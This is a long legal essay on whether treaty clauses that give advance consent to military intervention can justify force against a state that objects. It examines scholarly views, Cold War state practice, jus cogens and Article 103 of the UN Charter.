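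The third premise rests on the freedom of states to make treaties. In its 1923 judgment in the *Wimbledon* case, the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, held that the right to make international engagements is an attribute of sovereignty, even though each engagement restricts the state that makes it. A treaty is also better evidence of consent than most invitations. Its text is public, its signatories' authority is usually undisputed, and a parliament has often approved it, whereas a besieged government's request may be known only through the state that wants to send the troops. Hafner considers the form of consent unimportant, as long as the consent is explicit and leaves no doubt. The word "action" in the Treaty of Guarantee shows that a treaty can fail that test. Hafner cites Georg Ress, a writer on guarantee treaties, who held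 that a guarantee must cover a precise right and a well-defined legal situation.

### Old consent and a present refusal

The fourth premise is the contested one. Its supporters start from the rule that a treaty still binds a state after its government changes. They can add that the clause is a form of precommitment. A state that may later want to cheat reassures the other parties by giving up its power to block intervention, and this reassurance is worth little if the state can take that power back once its cheating is discovered. Harrell, a legal writer whom Hafner quotes, concluded that "a prior treaty agreement can trump the present wishes of the State government". He was writing about regional organizations such as the African Union and ECOWAS, and he thought the need for a collective decision would check abuse. His argument therefore offers less support to a clause that lets a single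 state act.

Hafner replies that if the target state objects, foreign military measures become an act of force against it, whether or not it had a legal right to object. If the objection breaks the treaty, the other parties may respond with *countermeasures*, steps that would normally be illegal but that an injured state may take to press a wrongdoer to comply. Under Article 50 of the Commission's articles, countermeasures may not include force. In the bombing case, the other parties could suspend trade concessions or stop performing certain obligations of their own, but they could not send the aircraft.

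This reply works well if the clause is a promise to give permission later. Someone who contracts to admit an inspector and then bars the door has broken the contract, but the breach does not by itself allow the inspector to break the door down. Supporters of the clause will say that the state gave its permission at signature and no later act is needed, so an objection has no effect unless the state can revoke that permission. Hafner's argument does not refute this position, because it assumes that a present objection outweighs earlier consent. It does show that supporters cannot rely only on the rule that treaties are binding, since that rule makes the refusal unlawful but does not make force a lawful response to it.

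Advance consent is least plausible when the state has refused the intervention and most plausible when it cannot answer, for example because its government has collapsed or rebels have cut it off from the outside world. In that case the treaty is the latest expression of the state's will, nothing contradicts it, and the argument for the clause does not need its fourth premise. The Congo case offers some support for relying on a state's silence. Raube cites Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias, who point out that the Court found an implied treaty invitation in the two states' practice and in the absence of any contradiction.

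### The Rhodes resolution

The Institute of International Law took a stricter position in its Rhodes resolution, *Military assistance on request* (2011). Under Article 4(3), a state that has agreed to assistance by treaty must still make a fresh request each time, so a treaty clause alone is not enough, even if it is detailed and nobody objects. Article 5 lets the requesting state withdraw its consent at any time, including consent it gave by treaty.

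The Institute had considered a milder rule two years earlier. Hafner's 2009 draft would have accepted a treaty as consent if it referred explicitly to a concrete situation in which the state wanted help, and would have required a further request only if the treaty promised military assistance in general terms. The members of his committee preferred a further request in every case, and Hafner noted that they took the same view of treaties of guarantee. The final resolution follows the committee, so it does not allow outsiders to act on a precise clause when the target state is silent, as the draft would have.

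The resolution carries weight because of the standing of its authors, but it is not law. It also does not directly cover the bombing case, because an air strike on a government's own facility is not assistance to that government. The resolution defines military assistance as sending troops to a state at that state's request. Article 2 limits the resolution to situations short of civil war, such as riots, isolated violence and terrorism, in which outsiders help the state against individuals or armed groups.

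Opponents and supporters of intervention clauses can draw opposite conclusions from this gap. An opponent can argue that if troops who come to help a government need a fresh request, troops who come to attack it need one even more. A supporter can reply that the rule makes sense only for assistance. A government that wants help can easily ask for it, but nobody expects a treaty violator to request force against itself, so requiring a request would in effect abolish enforcement clauses. The opponent can accept that consequence but must still show that the law requires it.

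Hafner seems to have accepted one exception. Under the 1977 treaties that returned the Panama Canal to Panama, the United States kept the right to use force to protect the canal's neutrality and the passage of ships. Hafner wrote that using this right would arguably need no fresh request, particularly because its purpose was not to assist Panama, and he placed it outside the subject of his report. But the right was narrow. When the United States ratified the treaties, it declared that it would never direct action under them against Panama's territorial integrity or political independence, and that they gave it no right to intervene in Panama's internal affairs. The exception therefore supports clauses with a narrow, defined purpose, but it leaves largely open whether such a clause would still authorize force if Panama refused. In the same report, Hafner maintained that a state may revoke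 even specific consent given by treaty.

### Where the scholars stand

Most of these writers accept that a treaty can record consent, but they disagree about what else is needed for the force to be lawful. Harrell most clearly supports applying the clause even when the state refuses consent at the time. Michael Reisman and Mahnoush Arsanjani, who advised Hafner's committee, took a similar view, saying that a state's power to revoke consent depends on the terms of the treaty. If so, a carefully written clause could still apply despite a later refusal.

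Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli authority on the law of war, said in the Institute's 2009 debate that customary law clearly permits one state to use force in another with the genuine consent of that state's central government. He added that the consenting state may revoke its consent at any time, whatever a treaty of guarantee provides. He reasoned that Article 2(4) concerns relations between states, so foreign troops who fight insurgents with the government's agreement do not breach it. That reasoning does not cover an attack on the government itself, which is force between states.

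Later writers on the subject most often cite David Wippman's 1995 article *Treaty-Based Intervention: Who Can Say No?* According to Hafner, Wippman strongly favours the state's right to revoke its consent. Elsewhere, Wippman admitted that the theoretical basis for the rule that consent can validate an intervention "is not entirely clear". A scholar can treat consent as effective without settling why it is, which makes it hard to predict how the rule applies to unfamiliar cases such as a strike on a treaty violator.

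Ian Brownlie, a leading British authority, was wary of the subject. In his 1963 book on the use of force, he wrote that the difficulty arises when the status of the consenting government is in doubt. In the 2009 debate, he objected that the word "assistance" was ambiguous and covered a wide range of events, and he accused liberal colleagues of making new parts for the old industry of intervention. Mohamed Bennouna, a Moroccan jurist, feared that the Institute would turn consent into a new exception to the ban on force, and said he would leave the commission if that was its aim.

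More recent work focuses on the timing of consent. Erika de Wet wrote a paper on it for the International Law Association committee and published a version in 2020 on whether assistance based on "ex-ante consent" violates Article 2(4). Agata Kleczkowska's article of the same year compares treaty authorization with ad hoc consent. Raube draws on her article to list deterring adversaries and protecting a status quo among the functions of intervention treaties. These functions partly answer the objection in Just Security that the clauses would have no legal significance if every case needed a new request. Even then, a treaty could deter rebels or foreign enemies who expect the government to call for help, though not the government, which would not request intervention against itself.

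Eliav Lieblich's 2013 book on intervention in civil wars is mainly part of the debate about limits on consent, and Corten cites it for the reading of "allowable" that leaves room for such limits. Raube treats the anticipatory invitation as a distinct legal concept and says that doctrine offers little clarity on it. She notes that states could in theory also issue such an invitation by unilateral declaration, but in practice they have used treaties.

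The weight of opinion is thus against relying on a clause to justify force when the target state objects. It is less settled whether a precise clause is enough when the state says nothing. Hafner's draft and the final resolution, written two years apart within the same institution, differ on this point.

### Hungary, Czechoslovakia, Afghanistan and Panama

State practice may be a better guide than scholarly opinion. Four Cold War interventions are relevant because in each the intervening state had a treaty with the target and a reason to avoid asking for its consent. Georg Nolte (2010), a German international lawyer, reviews them in an encyclopedia entry also titled *Intervention by Invitation*.

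The Soviet Union relied on the Warsaw Treaty, the 1955 alliance of the communist states of eastern Europe, when it crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956. On 1 November Imre Nagy's government announced that Hungary was leaving the alliance. Soviet forces attacked Budapest three days later, and Moscow said that a new Hungarian government under János Kádár had asked for help. A UN General Assembly committee examined the claim and concluded that calling in foreign troops to repress internal disorder is so serious that there should be no doubt that a duly constituted government made the request.

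The Soviet Union and several allies invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 to stop its government's reforms. They invoked their alliance treaties and said that Czechoslovak party and state leaders had asked for armed assistance. On 21 August the Czechoslovak representative told the Security Council that the troops had crossed the border without the knowledge of his country's authorities. The Soviet Union then changed its justification to what became known as the Brezhnev doctrine, which held that socialist states could act together when socialism in one of them was in danger.

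The Warsaw Treaty was a poor basis for invading either Hungary or Czechoslovakia. Its parties promised to help one another against an armed attack in Europe, and no outside state had attacked either country. Kunig's *Intervention, Prohibition of* lists Article 8 of the treaty among the regional provisions that expressly state the principle of non-intervention.

When the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, it cited a friendship treaty that the two states had signed in December 1978. The treaty provided for them to consult and to take security measures by agreement, so it did not allow either state to act over the other's objection. The Soviet Union also claimed to have been invited. Nolte reports that foreign criticism focused on how obviously implausible this claim was, because the Afghan leader was murdered two days after the invasion.

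When the United States invaded Panama in December 1989 to remove General Manuel Noriega, it had a treaty that mentioned force. President George H. W. Bush listed protecting the canal treaties among his aims, along with keeping Americans safe, defending democracy and fighting drug trafficking. The government also cited the agreement of Guillermo Endara, who had apparently won an election that Noriega's regime annulled that May, and who took the oath of office on an American base as the invasion began. Nolte considers the claimed invitation a minor factor in the American case and the restoration of democratic rule the main one. The canal treaties could not justify using force to restore democratic rule, because the United States had declared at ratification that they gave it no right to intervene in Panama's internal affairs.

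In all four cases, the acting state cited a treaty but also claimed a current invitation. Relying on the treaty alone could have been simpler, especially when the invitation was so easy to discredit. This suggests that even governments with little respect for the target's wishes did not expect others to accept old consent by itself. Bennouna, who studied intervention in internal conflicts, similarly found that states always offer "consent, plus something", such as a threat to foreign nationals or foreign support for the rebels.

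The evidence on this question is limited. Neither the Warsaw Treaty nor the Afghan treaty contained a real intervention clause, so the Soviet Union needed an invitation. Only the canal treaties contained a right to use force on the target's territory, and the invasion of Panama went well beyond it. Turkey's landing in Cyprus is still the best test of an intervention clause used without a current invitation, but other states never clearly answered the legal question it raised. Hafner's report cites the UN debates on Cyprus to support its view that such clauses are void, but the UN resolutions did not rule on whether the clause was valid.

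Other states' reactions are more informative. According to Nolte, a majority of states condemned each of the interventions he reviews from this period, including these last three, but the objectors almost never denied that a government may invite foreign troops. They disputed whether the invitation was genuine. In his view, states have not universally accepted that an advance invitation by treaty changes the applicable legal standards.

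Many treaties on military help also leave the final decision to the government concerned. France's defence agreements with its former African colonies provided for French intervention in internal conflicts at the request of the African government. The European Union's solidarity clause, Article 222 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, provides for help after a terrorist attack or disaster at the request of the affected state's political authorities. The Rhodes rule therefore fairly describes how states usually draft such agreements. But the same practice can support the opposite argument, since states that know how to require a request probably intended to do without one when they left it out, as in Cyprus.

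### Who speaks for the state

A rule that requires present consent or respects a present refusal must identify who may consent or refuse. Usually this is obvious. In his report, Hafner expects consent to come from the highest organs of the state, but allows another body of comparable rank to give it if, for example, rebels have arrested the head of state. That exception became relevant in Niger in 2023, when soldiers detained the president.

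It can be unclear who may consent when two governments claim the same state. The traditional test is effective control, which favours whoever governs most of the territory. Used alone, this test would deprive a government of the right to call for help just when a rebellion makes help necessary, and would give that right to a successful coup leader at once. Nolte therefore requires only minimal effectiveness, which a government keeps as long as it holds a sufficiently representative part of the country. Puppet regimes and governments in exile normally fail this test. A transitional government formed under a peace agreement generally needs the consent of its main factions before it can invite foreign forces.

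Since the Cold War, elections have become more important in deciding which government can invite foreign troops. According to Nolte, a freely and fairly elected government is presumed to have the authority to do so, and can arguably still do so after losing almost all control. The army overthrew President Jean-Bertrand Aristide of Haiti in 1991, but he kept his international standing until American-led forces restored him in 1994. After Adama Barrow won the Gambia's presidential election, the incumbent refused to leave. In 2017, Barrow took the oath in neighbouring Senegal and asked ECOWAS, the African Union and the UN for support. According to Raube, De Wet explains this as a case in which the sitting government's rival had won elections whose results other states and organizations widely endorsed. Dinstein preferred to ask instead which government was constitutional under the state's own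 law, because he regarded democracy as a political slogan that meant different things to different people.

In practice, recognition by other states often decides which authority can consent, but it fails when those states disagree. Dino Kritsiotis's *Intervention and the Problematisation of Consent* recounts that in 2019 Juan Guaidó, the Venezuelan opposition leader, asked the American military for help with "strategic planning", while China, Russia, Turkey and Cuba continued to back President Nicolás Maduro. The Security Council can provide a more authoritative answer, but only if no permanent member objects. Corten finds that it did so in recent interventions, including those in Mali, Yemen and the Gambia.

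An intervention clause partly avoids this problem, because the treaty binds the state whichever government is in power. After a coup, the acting states can rely on the clause without first establishing that the ousted president still holds office. They must still decide whose refusal counts, and the clause is easiest to defend if those refusing are soldiers whom nobody else recognizes as a government.

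The government in the bombing case has a much stronger claim to speak for the state. It controls the country, other states recognize it, and it may have won an election, so its refusal counts as the state's under any of these tests. The acting state might instead recognize an opposition leader and have that person request the intervention. After Kádár in Hungary and Endara in Panama, other states would have good reason to ask who chose the new government.

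## Whether the ban on force can be waived at all

An intervention clause that conflicts with jus cogens has no legal effect, even if it clearly records real consent from a government with full authority to give it. If the clause in the bombing case conflicts with jus cogens, the government need not argue that it may withdraw consent, because its predecessors never had the power to agree to the strike.

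### What happens to a treaty that conflicts with jus cogens

Article 53 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a peremptory norm as one that the international community of states as a whole accepts as a norm "from which no derogation is permitted" (FCDO, 1980). Only a later norm of the same rank can modify it. To derogate is to agree on a different rule. States often do this, because most international law applies only until the states concerned agree otherwise. Two neighbours may agree to let each other's boats fish in their waters, but they may not agree to allow slave trading between them.

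A treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm when the parties conclude it. Under Article 64, if a norm becomes peremptory later, any existing treaty that conflicts with it "becomes void and terminates".

Under Article 44(5), a conflict with a peremptory norm that already existed when the treaty was concluded voids the whole treaty. With most other defects, Article 44 allows a party to challenge a single clause and keep the rest, if the clause is separable in practice, was not an essential basis of the other parties' consent, and can be removed without making it unjust to continue performing the rest. If the treaty in the bombing case has forty articles on inspections and one on air strikes, and the article on air strikes conflicts with such a norm, the inspectors lose their right of entry too.

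The International Law Commission's *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2022), a set of conclusions with commentary, follows these rules and adds that the parties must undo, as far as possible, the consequences of anything they did in reliance on the offending provision. They need not undo what they did under provisions that do not conflict with the norm, so past inspections would stand. If the norm became peremptory only after the parties made the treaty, those provisions can survive on conditions like those in Article 44.

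That distinction bears on Cyprus, at least by analogy, because the Treaty of Guarantee predates the Convention. If Article IV permits force, and the ban on force was already peremptory in 1960, the severance proposed in the opinion Turkey published is impossible, and the promises against partition are void too. Yet the Security Council relied on those promises in 1983. Its members may have thought that Article IV did not permit force, or that it did not conflict with jus cogens. They may also not have considered the point.

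A state that considers a treaty void must notify the other parties under Article 65 and normally give them at least three months to object. If the dispute is still unresolved twelve months after an objection, Article 66 lets any party to it take a jus cogens question to the International Court of Justice. Even if a state has gone years without objecting to the clause, it may raise the point for the first time when another party invokes the treaty against it, because the rule in Article 45, under which a state can lose some objections through acquiescence, does not extend to jus cogens. This procedure governs when the state may stop performing the treaty, and it is hard to see how it could make a strike lawful in the meantime.

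### The objection and who holds it

No treaty may set aside a peremptory norm, and the ban on force is one. An intervention clause sets the ban aside between its parties by allowing one to use force against another in ways that Article 2(4) forbids. The clause is therefore void, and so is the rest of the treaty.

The scholars usually associated with this argument hold a more careful version of it. Patrick Butchard, a law lecturer at Edge Hill University in England, quotes two of them in *Territorial Integrity, Political Independence, and Consent* (2020). Giorgio Gaja, an Italian jurist, told the Commission in a 2006 report that a state may validly consent to a specific intervention. He thought a general consent that let another state "intervene militarily on its own initiative" would be inconsistent with the peremptory norm. Corten accepts that a treaty is enough for the mere presence or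 passage of foreign troops, but finds it hard to imagine how a genuine use of force could be lawful without consent given at the time. Gaja objects to broad consent, so a narrow clause might satisfy him. It would not satisfy Corten, who objects to advance consent to force.

On 29 December 1979, days after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, Roberts Owen, the legal adviser of the U.S. State Department, considered whether the Soviet–Afghan friendship treaty could support the invasion. In a memorandum that the International Law Commission cites, he wrote that if it did, the treaty "would be void under contemporary principles of international law", because it would conflict with the peremptory norm in Article 2(4). This is an unusually direct statement, but Owen's government wanted the invasion condemned. If his principle applies to every intervention clause, it also applies to the American right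 to use force in the Panama Canal treaties, which the United States had signed two years earlier.

States have rarely relied on Article 53 to invalidate a treaty, which the Commission explains by saying that they seldom make treaties that conflict with peremptory norms. One of its few judicial examples is a 1993 judgment in which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights considered an old agreement between the Netherlands and the Saramaka, a community in Suriname. The Saramaka had promised to capture escaped slaves and return them to slavery, and the Court held that the agreement, if it was a treaty at all, was void. Consent complicates the objection to an intervention clause because the state that would suffer has signed the treaty, unlike the people who would have suffered under the Saramaka agreement.

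### Whether the whole ban is peremptory

In 1966 the Commission called the Charter's law on the use of force "a conspicuous example" of a jus cogens rule, and the International Court of Justice referred to support for that view in the Nicaragua case. But the Commission's 2022 conclusions end with a list of eight peremptory norms, and the one on force is "the prohibition of aggression". Aggression covers the more serious uses of force, so a reader might infer that states can now agree to lesser ones.

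The list is poor evidence for that inference. The Commission explains that it collected norms it had called peremptory in earlier work, kept the earlier wording, and did not apply its own test for identifying such norms. It adds that the list omits other norms it has called peremptory, and it recalls its 1966 remark about the use of force in its comments on the entry for aggression. Völkerrechtsblog's *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* criticizes the Commission for working out a method and then compiling the list without it. Governments have also been unenthusiastic about the project. The Commission asked the UN General Assembly to commend the conclusions to states, but a draft resolution in the Assembly's legal committee (2023) only took note of them and of the range of comments governments had made.

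Under the Commission's test, states must accept a rule as binding, and a very large and representative majority must also accept that no derogation from it is possible. States constantly affirm the ban on force, but a statement that force is illegal does not show that the speaker thinks no treaty could permit it. Corten has assembled a body of state opinion that, in Butchard's view, confirms the ban's peremptory status. Gaja is more cautious than his 2006 report might suggest. In his introduction to Cannizzaro's lecture collection *The Present and Future of Jus Cogens* (2015), he recalls that the Italian judge Gaetano Morelli was not convinced in 1968 that the ban was peremptory. Gaja calls it an open question whether state practice could prove the ban's status today.

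The answer may not matter much in the bombing case, because an air strike that destroys a large plant would probably count as aggression. The General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes the bombardment of another state's territory, although the Security Council may decide that a particular act is too minor to count. The narrower reading would help a clause that allowed only smaller uses of force, such as a raid to seize equipment or the sabotage of a machine. Such a clause would not be void under Article 53, but it would still have to overcome Article 2(4) itself and the Charter's priority over other treaties.

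Under the same definition, foreign troops commit aggression if they break their host's terms, which implies that troops who keep to those terms do not. Consent therefore helps determine what counts as aggression, even though nearly everyone regards the ban on aggression as peremptory.

### Waiver or boundary

Like the justification account, the objection may also rule out present consent, since states cannot suspend a peremptory norm even briefly. Its defenders must explain why an intervention clause waives the norm but present consent does not.

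In its commentary to Article 26 of its articles on state responsibility, the Commission states that one state cannot release another from a peremptory norm, "whether by treaty or otherwise", but accepts that consent may matter to a foreign military presence. Troops in an invited garrison need not fire at anyone, so the example does little to justify an air strike on the host. It does establish that consent can affect how a peremptory norm applies without being an attempt to escape it.

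James Crawford, who guided the articles through their final stage, wrote in 1999 that some peremptory norms, including the ban on force, contain an "intrinsic" element of consent. He thought it might be necessary to distinguish consent that applies Article 2(4), which may be valid, from consent that displaces it entirely, which is not. Butchard objects, with some justification, that Crawford did not explain where in Article 2(4) the consent is found or how much consent is too much.

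Domestic law has rules of both kinds. The law of trespass does not apply to invited guests, so a householder who invites one has not waived it. The ban on slavery still protects a person who agrees to become a slave, because the law does not leave the choice to him. Like the law of trespass, the ban on force protects control over territory, which a state may exercise by letting others in. But the ban also protects other states. In the Commission's account, all states have a legal interest in a peremptory norm, and any of them may hold a violator responsible. The target state can decide who enters its own territory, but it cannot waive other states' interest in peace.

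A strike that the target state accepts barely affects that wider interest. If the target state fights back, there is a real danger that other states will be drawn in. This is the best reason to think that a clause authorizing force may be harmless while the target state agrees but amount to a waiver of the ban once it refuses.

Anyone who relies on the jus cogens objection in the bombing case must therefore first show that the government's refusal ends the consent given in the treaty. If that consent is still valid, the strike has the target state's consent and the parties have waived nothing. If it is not, the strike is ordinary illegal force, and a clause that claims to permit it conflicts with the ban.

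The objection does make losing that argument much more serious, since the whole treaty may be void, not only the permission to strike. The Commission reduces this risk somewhat by recommending that lawyers read a doubtful rule, as far as possible, consistently with the peremptory norm. A court could read a vague clause as allowing force only while the target state agrees, or as allowing only peaceful measures, which is how Greece reads the clause on Cyprus. It could not do this with a clause that expressly allowed force over the target government's objection. Drafters therefore face a trade-off, because explicit wording is the best evidence of consent but also makes the treaty hardest to save.

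### Konchak's argument from sovereignty

The most developed defence of such clauses against the jus cogens objection is *An Option for ECOWAS?* (2024), which Peter Konchak, a U.S. Army lawyer, wrote in a personal capacity about the ECOWAS threat to Niger. Konchak starts from the ordinary case of invitation, where foreign force is lawful when the authority that exercises a state's sovereignty permits it. He infers that the ban protects only the state's exclusive authority over the use of force on its territory.

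States limit their authority by treaty in many fields, and a state may even agree to let another absorb it. Konchak reasons that a state must therefore be able to give up part of its authority over force. In his view, parties to an intervention clause rearrange their sovereign rights so that, in the stated conditions, the right is no longer exclusive, rather than agreeing that one may violate the other's exclusive right. The clause restricts later governments, but he does not regard this as a loss of the state's autonomy, because the state exercised its sovereignty in accepting the restriction.

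Konchak finds support in the UN Charter for the view that states can waive the ban on force. The Nuremberg tribunal interpreted the 1928 Kellogg-Briand Pact as allowing states to fight one another only in self-defence. Article 42 of the Charter then added a second ground, authorization by the Security Council, and states do not treat force on that ground as a violation of customary law. Konchak thinks the most logical explanation is that UN members ceded some of their authority over force when they accepted the Charter. If so, the ban already allows states to give general consent by treaty, decades in advance, to force against a government that resists.

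This is a strong point, and the usual answers to it are weak. Gaja wrote that it is "clear" that the Council's powers do not breach the norm, and Corten that it "goes without saying". Butchard observes that neither explains why the Council differs from anyone else who receives general consent by treaty. One possible explanation is that the Council's powers are part of the peremptory norm. Butchard rejects it because such norms bind all states, but the Council's powers cannot bind a state outside the UN.

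Konchak's argument from sovereignty is more vulnerable. His critics, whom he calls "many scholars" without naming them, accept that a state can consent to force on its territory but deny that it can authorize force against itself, since that is necessarily coercive. In the bombing case, the target state's air defences are firing and its ambassador is protesting in New York. A state needs the ban in these circumstances, but Konchak has to say that a treaty signed ten years earlier stops it from applying. Law can permit coercion that would otherwise be illegal, as when a bailiff with a court order takes a debtor's furniture. But the bailiff acts for a court with authority over both creditor and debtor, while the acting state is the target state's legal equal.

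It is also doubtful that a state's power to be absorbed into another implies a power to surrender part of its authority. The power to give up a status entirely does not always include the power to keep it on reduced terms. A citizen may renounce citizenship and lose the vote, for example, but may not sell the vote while remaining a citizen. A state that has accepted an intervention clause is still a state and a UN member, so Article 2(4) still protects it.

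There is a practical reason to deny states this power. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the Charter. That rule does not cover a weak state that signs because it needs a loan, a market or an ally. If any valid treaty clause could waive the ban, a powerful state could get its neighbours' permission to use force against them, much as the United States got Cuba's in 1903, and the states most in need of protection would be the most likely to lose it. Konchak limits his conclusion to regional organizations, whose members must decide together. But if a state can cede its authority over force to an organization, the same reasoning lets it cede that authority to a neighbouring state.

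Konchak shows that consenting to force in advance by treaty is not always a forbidden waiver. If it were, the UN Charter would be one too, because its members agree in advance to force authorized by the Security Council. He does not show that a treaty can give the same authority to a single state or to whatever group of states signs it.

### Limits that consent cannot remove

Butchard offers a reason for treating the Council differently. Article 2(4) protects a state's territory and independence, but it also forbids force "in any other manner inconsistent with the Purposes of the United Nations". In his account, a state can consent to limits on the first protection because it derives from the state's own sovereignty, but it cannot consent to force that conflicts with the UN's purposes, because those are not the state's to waive.

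He bases this on the drafting of the Charter in San Francisco in 1945. Smaller states feared the Security Council as well as their neighbours, and Czechoslovakia and Norway sought limits on its coercive powers. Other delegates thought the Charter's opening principles already protected smaller states. Australia cited its own amendment, which put "territorial integrity" and "political independence" into Article 2(4). Butchard concludes that the article binds even the Council, which had power over members only because they consented to it. The committee that drafted the article reported that "the unilateral use of force or similar coercive measures is not authorized or admitted". On this reading, self-defence and force authorized by the Council are compatible with the ban, but unilateral force is not, whatever its aim.

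The argument then depends on what "unilateral" means. Butchard suggests that it covers force outside the UN system, on the initiative of a state or coalition, without the present or "informed" consent of the target state. General and imprecise permission to intervene at any time does not meet this standard of consent, because the target state has no say in what happens. A precise clause might meet it, since a state that agreed to a defined operation knew what it was accepting. Butchard's test is less strict about treaties than Corten's, but he says the subject needs more investigation.

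Even precise consent has other limits. A state may cede territory by peaceful agreement, but its consent to a use of force cannot justify annexation. An acting state that uses chemical weapons or attacks civilians disproportionately may itself threaten international peace, and so breach Article 2(4) as well as the law of war. Butchard also considers force that undermines the peaceful settlement of a dispute by targeting a third state's property, nationals or interests in the consenting state. This could easily arise in the bombing case, since the forbidden plant may contain another country's equipment or employ its engineers, and the target state's signature does not settle that country's claims.

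Butchard's account has two weaknesses. The exchanges he cites from 1945 mostly concern limits on the Security Council, and he has to extend them to agreements between states. The purposes in Article 1 of the Charter are also very broad. They include maintaining peace, settling disputes peacefully and promoting human rights, so a determined lawyer could argue that almost any military operation conflicts with them. Supporters of a clause could cite the same article, which includes "effective collective measures" to prevent and remove threats to the peace. Destroying a dangerous plant might be such a measure. The word "collective" fits a strike that all the parties have approved better than one that a single party launches alone.

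### Three hard cases

A treaty allowing either of two states to bomb a third is void on every view, including Konchak's. The third state has not consented, and under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention a treaty creates no obligations for a non-party without its consent. In the UN debates on the law of treaties, the Netherlands gave the 1938 Munich agreement as a rare example of a treaty contrary to international public order. That agreement handed part of Czechoslovakia to Germany, and the Czechoslovak government was excluded from the negotiations. The ban on force therefore does restrict what states may agree, and Article 53 applies to some treaties whichever view of consent is right. This also creates a risk for drafters. If a treaty allowed strikes on non-parties as well as parties, the permission to strike non-parties would conflict with jus cogens, and Article 44(5) would invalidate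 the rest of the treaty, including any consent its own members had given.

Konchak relies most heavily on the example of a merger. When East Germany joined the Federal Republic in 1990, its territory came under another state's army, and nobody thought that this breached the ban on force, because East Germany had ceased to exist and there was no longer a second state to protect. Suppose, however, that a government signs a merger treaty and a new government refuses to go through with it a week before the date. The refusal may breach the treaty, and the other state may claim compensation or take peaceful countermeasures, but few lawyers would say that it may send in tanks to complete the merger. If a state can agree to a merger without agreeing to have it imposed by force, then the power to merge does not prove a power to license an attack. Konchak could reply that an ordinary merger treaty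 contains no permission to use force, whereas an intervention clause does. That is true, but his argument then depends on the clause, and the comparison with mergers no longer supports it.

The third case is the most favourable to the clause. A state agrees by treaty that if it restarts a named reactor at a named site, a named neighbour may destroy the building in a single air strike. This is the kind of specific consent that Gaja accepts, and it probably counts as informed under Butchard's test. In Crawford's terms it comes close to consent that applies Article 2(4), because the ban still protects the state against any other strike. Only Corten's requirement of consent at the time of the strike clearly rules it out, and that objection disappears if the government evacuates the building and lets the aircraft come. If the government refuses, the jus cogens objection again depends on whether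 the refusal cancels the consent.

The clause in the bombing case lies between that licence and a blanket one. It specifies a kind of facility and a kind of force, but not the place, the date or the attacker. It also does not settle who decides that a building is a forbidden facility, which may be its most serious gap. If the acting state decides, it is intervening on its own initiative, which Gaja thought no general consent could authorize. The clause would be easier to defend if a body accepted by the target state and not controlled by the acting state had to confirm the breach before any aircraft took off.

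## Whether the Charter overrides the clause

Even if a clause survives the jus cogens objection, the UN Charter may still override it. In the bombing case, the target state can accept that the treaty is valid, yet argue that the other parties have a duty as UN members not to attack it, which no other treaty can displace. It would rely on Article 103, which ranks the Charter above other treaties, and perhaps on Article 53, which limits what regional bodies may do without Security Council authorization.

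### What Article 103 does

Under Article 103, a UN member's Charter obligations "shall prevail" over conflicting obligations under any other international agreement. This applies even if the other agreement is newer, although a later treaty normally displaces an earlier one between the same parties. For this reason, Koplow (2016) calls the Charter's status "constitutional" in *You're Gonna Need a Bigger Boat*, which proposes a way to enforce nuclear disarmament without the Security Council.

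Article 103 gives Charter obligations priority over a conflicting treaty but does not void the treaty. In 1992 the Security Council required Libya to surrender two men suspected of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Libya answered that the 1971 Montreal Convention on attacks against civil aviation allowed it to try them itself. The International Court of Justice declined to protect that claimed right while the case was pending, because Libya's duty to carry out Council decisions appeared to prevail over the Convention. The Convention remained in force for Libya and its other parties.

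If Article 103 applies in the bombing case, the parties cannot rely on the article about air strikes, but the articles on inspections continue to apply. The article on air strikes stays in the treaty, and the parties could use it if the Council authorized a strike. A conflict with jus cogens, by contrast, could void the whole treaty, and no Council vote could revive it. As Alipour and Szalai (2022) note, Article 103 gives Council decisions a kind of supremacy, but the Council must still respect jus cogens norms, which allow no derogation.

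Lawyers sometimes treat the two rules as one. Konchak reports an argument that an intervention clause is "void under Article 103", but the article's wording does not support this. Louis Henkin, a leading American international lawyer whom Koplow quotes, wrote after the invasion of Panama that a treaty authorizing it would be void because the Charter prevails over inconsistent treaties and because Article 2(4) is jus cogens. Only the second reason supports that conclusion.

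### A right without a duty

Article 103 gives Charter obligations priority over conflicting obligations under other agreements, but the clause in the bombing case imposes no obligation to attack. It permits the parties to strike a forbidden plant, so a party that does not strike complies with both treaties. On a literal reading, neither the attacking state nor the target state has conflicting obligations. The clause may oblige the target state to tolerate the strike, but the Charter does not oblige it to resist, because self-defence under Article 51 is a right.

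Lawyers who find a conflict reply that the acting state's duty under Article 2(4) prevails over its treaty right. If Article 103 ignored permissions, any two members could escape a Charter prohibition by giving each other permission to violate it. The Lockerbie order supports this reply, because Libya claimed a right under the Montreal Convention and the Court let the Charter duty prevail. But that order was provisional and concerned a binding Council decision. According to *Article 103 of the United Nations Charter*, a law article on the provision's wider uses, courts and scholars have discussed Article 103's effect only in cases involving such decisions. The bombing case would test whether Article 2(4) itself prevails, with no Council decision involved.

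A similar dispute concerns whether Article 103 gives priority to Council resolutions that authorize states to act without requiring them to, a question Kolb (2004) examines in *Does Article 103 of the Charter of the United Nations Apply*. Courts reached different conclusions in the case of Hilal al-Jedda, whom British forces in Iraq detained without trial under a resolution that authorized internment. In 2007 Britain's highest court held that Article 103 gave this authority priority over his right to liberty under the European Convention on Human Rights. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights found no conflict, because the resolution had not obliged Britain to intern anyone. Kolb describes the main aim of Article 103 as making UN action to maintain peace effective. If that aim guides interpretation, it would be odd to let a few members authorize force among themselves because their treaty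 permits it rather than requires it.

The literal reading also does little to help the acting state. Even if Article 103 does not apply, Article 2(4) still does, and the acting state must explain how a treaty among a few members could change it. Under Article 41 of the Vienna Convention, some parties to a multilateral treaty may modify it among themselves only if they leave the other parties' rights intact and do not undermine the treaty's overall purpose. An exemption from the ban on force would have trouble meeting either condition.

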